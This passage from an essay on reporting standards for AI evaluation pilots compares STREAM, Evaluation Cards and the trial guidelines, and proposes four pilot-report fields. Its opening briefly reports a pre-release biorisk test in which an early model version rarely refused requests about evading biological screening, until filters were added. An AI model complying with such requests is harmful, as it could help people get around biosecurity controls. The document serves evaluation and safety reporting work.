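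A developer can replace a model during even a quick pilot, so correct and important results can soon be out of date. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside evaluation of the model's biological risks. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and got updated configurations on 6 November. It submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. In the first few days, SecureBio found that an early version without OpenAI's separate biological filters rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

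A pilot is still useful if the model is updated before the main study, because many of its findings are about the test rather than the model. Ambiguous items, an unreliable grader and a cost per run that exceeds the budget will still be problems with the next version. Other results, such as failure rates and the share of items on which two models differ, apply only to the version tested. A report can separate the two kinds of findings and name a few items to repeat on each new version before the main study begins.

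SecureBio's case also shows why "do not proceed" is ambiguous in an AI evaluation. In a clinical pilot, it means that the main trial should not go ahead as planned. In a model evaluation, it could also mean that the company should not release the model, and the two decisions can differ. If a model fails a dangerous prompt in 30 of 50 attempts, the evaluators may have good reason to continue testing even though the company should delay the release. If the grader mislabels a third of the answers, the evaluators should pause to fix it, but that problem doesn't show whether the model is safe.

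The pilot extension's criteria can cover both the study and the release if the team writes them as two lists. The first would contain criteria for the study, such as the share of answers that two graders label differently, and the evaluators could decide on these themselves. The second would state which confirmed failures the team will report to the company at once and who can delay the release. The second list needs more than a threshold from a small sample, because a pilot with no failures in 50 independent attempts is still compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

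## What AI reporting standards already ask of a small study

At least two reporting standards proposed for AI evaluations since 2025 already cover pilots. Both treat a pilot as a step in preparing a larger evaluation, to be described in a few lines of that evaluation's report. The pilot extension is for a report on the pilot itself. This difference matters most when the larger evaluation never takes place, because nobody then writes the report that would have described the pilot.

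### Pilots as a step towards something larger

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) include more detailed questions about pilots in *EVALUATION CARDS*. They reviewed 52 papers on AI evaluation, extracted 730 recommendations and condensed them into a checklist of 32 items with more than 100 sub-items. The checklist is a draft for a Delphi survey, a method also used to develop the pilot extension.

Under this checklist, authors state which systems they piloted and what the pilot was for, such as feasibility, finding failures or checking the scoring. They explain how they looked for unreliable graders and for scores close to the maximum. They describe how they kept pilot items separate from the final test and the rules for any changes after the pilot. Before the main run, they publish a protocol with hypotheses, methods and decision criteria, check that the items and scoring code are ready, and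 record the results they expect. A separate sub-item calls for a power analysis or another justification of the sample size.

An author who answered all of this would have most of a good pilot report. The checklist's main omission is the decision whether to go ahead with the larger study. Its examples of decisions are about the product, such as whether to ship it, redesign it or monitor it more closely. A company could therefore state exactly which failure rate would delay a release without saying how unreliable the grader would have to be for the company to stop the study.

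Evaluation Cards do not record whether there was a pilot. A card is a web page, filled in mostly by software, that gathers what is publicly known about a model's or benchmark's results. Reuel and colleagues included only facts likely to appear in published material, and left it to preregistration systems to record pilot runs and advance commitments.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines for trials of people using AI. Under guideline 27, researchers should test the full protocol on people who will not be in the main study. They should check whether participants understand the instructions, raters agree and the software works, then report all the findings and any resulting changes. This is an external pilot, so the guideline would have ruled out Hartmann's decision to keep six pilot students in the main analysis.

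Guideline 9, on sample size, fits a main study much better than a pilot. It calls for a power analysis with a significance threshold of 0.005 and suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if the field has no benchmarks, which is safer than relying on the difference observed in a small pilot. But at 80% power, this requires about 170 to 300 people per group, so a pilot that followed the guideline would need more than twice as many people as Hong and colleagues randomised in their whole trial. Pilots need an exception. It would be enough for them to meet item 7a of the pilot extension, which requires only a rationale for the sample size.

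Two other guidelines come close to what a pilot needs. Guideline 32 recommends setting thresholds in advance for problems such as dropout or poor data, with a review, pause or halt if a threshold is crossed. These work like progression criteria, except that they apply while the main study is running. Under guideline 19, the abstract states whether the trial's phase is proof of concept, efficacy, effectiveness or implementation, with no option for a pilot. METR told participants in its 2025 trial that the study was a pilot, but could have satisfied this guideline without telling readers.

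### Thresholds without a reason for the size of the test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. They cover benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin and colleagues did not design the criteria for red teaming or for trials with people, which they think raise further reporting questions.

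STREAM covers advance criteria well. For full credit, a company must state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether it chose those scores before or after the test. Another criterion covers the evidence that would prove the company's conclusions wrong. If a test contributes little to the safety assessment, as would be true of many pilots, the company can get full credit on the thresholds by saying so plainly.

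STREAM is weaker on sample size. Companies report the number of items and, if they used only part of a longer test, how they chose that part, but they do not have to explain why the number is large enough. Without that explanation, a threshold can mislead. In one of the sample entries, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. A model with a true accuracy of 65% would still score below 60% about one time in five on a test of 48 independent right-or-wrong questions, and the company would wrongly rule out the capability. With 200 questions, this would happen about 6% of the time. STREAM calls for a measure of uncertainty, so a careful reader could discover the problem afterwards, but the company would not have had to consider it when choosing the number of questions.

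Some of STREAM's other provisions would also be useful in a pilot standard. Under STREAM, companies state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. This is clearly worth reporting, since SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the release. Companies may also withhold hazardous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body publishes a statement about them. The organisers of a red-teaming pilot could use the same arrangement to prove that they had set their criteria in advance without publishing them.

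### The three standards side by side

| What a pilot report should contain | STREAM | Evaluation Cards checklist | Guidelines for randomised AI trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives of the pilot | – | Goals such as feasibility or finding failures | Testing instructions, measures and software |
| Reason for the sample size | Number of items, without a reason | Power analysis or other justification | Power analysis with a strict threshold |
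| Criteria set in advance | Scores that rule a capability in or out | Published protocol with decision criteria | Primary outcome, and thresholds for pausing or stopping |
| Losses along the way | Items used, out of how many | Rules for including and excluding items | Flow diagram, and exclusions with reasons |
| Pilot findings and resulting changes | – | Diagnostics, and rules for revising items | All findings and changes |
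| Limits on conclusions | How strong the evidence from a score is | Valid and invalid interpretations | Populations and settings the results do not cover |
| Decision about the main study | – | – | Follow-up studies that are still needed |

A dash means the standard has no separate item on the point. STREAM has the most dashes because it covers finished evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues wanted companies to describe what they already do, without much extra work. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a company that used a benchmark would get no credit for a careful pilot that the benchmark's creators described in their own paper.

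The bottom row is nearly empty because all three standards take the larger evaluation for granted. The row on conclusions has a related gap. Authors have to explain how far their results apply, but none of the three standards advises against relying on a pilot's effect sizes, as the pilot extension does. A team could satisfy all three and still base its main study on a difference seen in 20 people.

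The idea of pilot reporting already exists in AI evaluation, but it has developed with little reference to the clinical version. For example, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites CONSORT 2010 and its extension for AI, but not the extension for pilot trials.

### Dated plans and model versions

Two other proposals are not in the table because they serve different purposes. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a procedure for planning an evaluation, which they think will be most valuable to small and medium-sized teams with no established way of working. A team sets its goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan, and registers the plan before continuing. It can return to an earlier stage, but it documents and justifies any departures from the plan. A first round of testing may also lead to new goals and a second round.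 For a pilot, registration would give readers a dated record of the progression criteria, even if the team never submitted its work to a journal.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) puts forward a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for public comment. Its 13 items cover which model version researchers tested and how they elicited its performance. These details would also help a team decide which pilot findings still hold if a newer model comes out before the main study.

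The guidelines for clinical AI are older. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to CONSORT for trials of AI systems in medicine, covering subjects such as the algorithm's version and how people work with it. Like CONSORT, it is not designed for feasibility studies. DECIDE-AI (2022) is the closest existing guideline to a pilot standard for AI. It covers early-stage evaluations of clinical decision-support systems, which are programs that help doctors choose a diagnosis or treatment. A pilot differs from these evaluations because it examines a planned study rather than an immature system. The pilot extension makes a similar distinction by excluding small proof-of-concept trials of new drugs.

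### What authors leave out when nothing requires it

Many AI evaluation papers omit facts more basic than a sample-size rationale. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models. Of the papers they examined in full text, only 18.4% gave the date of the tests. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts present conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A pilot of two models on fifty prompts would be especially weak evidence for such a broad claim.

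The missing dates also make the audit harder to interpret. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best one available at the time, using an index on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was about 10.5 points across all the papers they could score, but only 3.5 points among the 746 that stated when the tests took place. Perhaps careful teams both report dates and test better models, or perhaps estimating the missing dates exaggerated the gap. The gap exists in both groups, but its size is much less certain.

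Reuel and colleagues found even larger omissions when they applied their cards to 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information they looked for, equivalent to three of 28 fields, and the field for a preregistration link was empty for every benchmark. The median is low partly because most of the background information comes from automatically generated descriptions. Only 211 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark had none, and its creators may have published facts that the software did not collect.

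This problem is less likely to affect another of their comparisons. For 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark, both the model's developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. The outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none. Developers may well have recorded these settings internally, but readers of a company's small study can't rely on seeing them.

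Nobody had asked most of these authors to follow the checklists, so these figures do not measure compliance. Having a checklist is also not enough, since clinical authors often leave out progression criteria years after the CONSORT extension for pilot trials appeared.

### Whether another checklist would change anything

The objection to a new standard for AI pilots is that it would add work without improving the studies. Reuel and colleagues write that checklists impose a high cognitive burden, make different teams repeat the same work, and have not been widely adopted. Companies also write their model reports under commercial deadlines, so an extra form is likely to get little attention. The problem is worse for small studies, because a form with 100 questions could take longer to fill in than the pilot took to run.

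The doubt about conduct is more serious. A team can fill in a form after the study and make poor decisions look deliberate. Carro and colleagues warn that factsheets completed afterwards can "wash questionable practices" and give a false sense of quality. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly flawed evaluation can meet every criterion. There is little evidence that standards improve the work itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that nobody has yet piloted its guidelines or tested whether following them leads to better research.

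Adding a few fields for pilots to existing standards could avoid much of the burden. Clinical researchers took a similar approach with SPIRIT, a 2013 guideline for the protocols of full-scale trials. In *A guide to the reporting of protocols of pilot and feasibility trials*, Thabane and Lancaster (2019) explained how to use SPIRIT for pilots until a dedicated version was ready. They adapted its items on objectives, outcomes, sample size and analysis, and added one on why the trial needs a pilot. The rest could stay nearly as it was. Gringras and Salahshoor likewise designed VERSIO-AI as a small addition to whichever guideline a study already follows.

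Four fields would cover most of what is missing for AI pilots: (1) what the team wanted to learn and why the sample was large enough for that; (2) which results would have led the team to continue, change the design or stop, and when it decided this; (3) what happened to the pilot's items or participants afterwards; and (4) whether the main study will go ahead. The Evaluation Cards checklist would mainly need the second and fourth. STREAM would need all four, but they would apply only to companies that report a pilot.

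An entry for an invented pilot of an automatic grader shows how little writing this takes:

> We compared the grader with a human on 50 answers, enough to measure disagreement to within about 8 percentage points. On 3 March, before the test, we decided to go ahead with the main study if they disagreed on less than 10% of answers, revise the instructions if they disagreed on 10% to 20%, and stop if they disagreed on more than 20%. They disagreed on four answers (8%, interval 3% to 19%). We will run the main study unchanged and exclude these 50 answers from it.

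The result rules out stopping, but it doesn't rule out a need for revision, because the interval extends well past 10%. The team might have been wiser to revise its instructions, and the entry gives readers enough information to point that out.

The wording of the fields matters because a question like "Did you set progression criteria?" is easy to answer with a yes. The DECISION+ team could have done so truthfully. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by replacing vague questions with concrete ones, such as whether anyone had reviewed the answer key independently. An equivalent question for a pilot is which result would have stopped the study.

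*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues against using a reduced version of its guidelines because they depend on one another. Preregistration, for example, gives weak protection if authors do not disclose all their outcomes. The four fields also depend on one another, since undated criteria prove little and a sample size cannot be justified without an objective. This is a reason to add all four together, but it does not justify requiring the other hundred answers from a team with fifty prompts.

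Someone still has to enforce these standards. *Pilot and Feasibility Studies* requires authors to submit the completed pilot checklist with their results, as Thabane and Lancaster note. Gringras and Salahshoor want journal editors and reviewers to enforce VERSIO-AI, and funders to make grants conditional on the same disclosures. Neither approach covers a company that publishes its own report. Evaluation Cards show readers which fields are empty but give no grade, while STREAM lets outsiders score a report, with one point for each criterion met and half a point for each partly met. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two recent model reports to check whether different readers would give similar scores, then rewrote parts of STREAM using their feedback.
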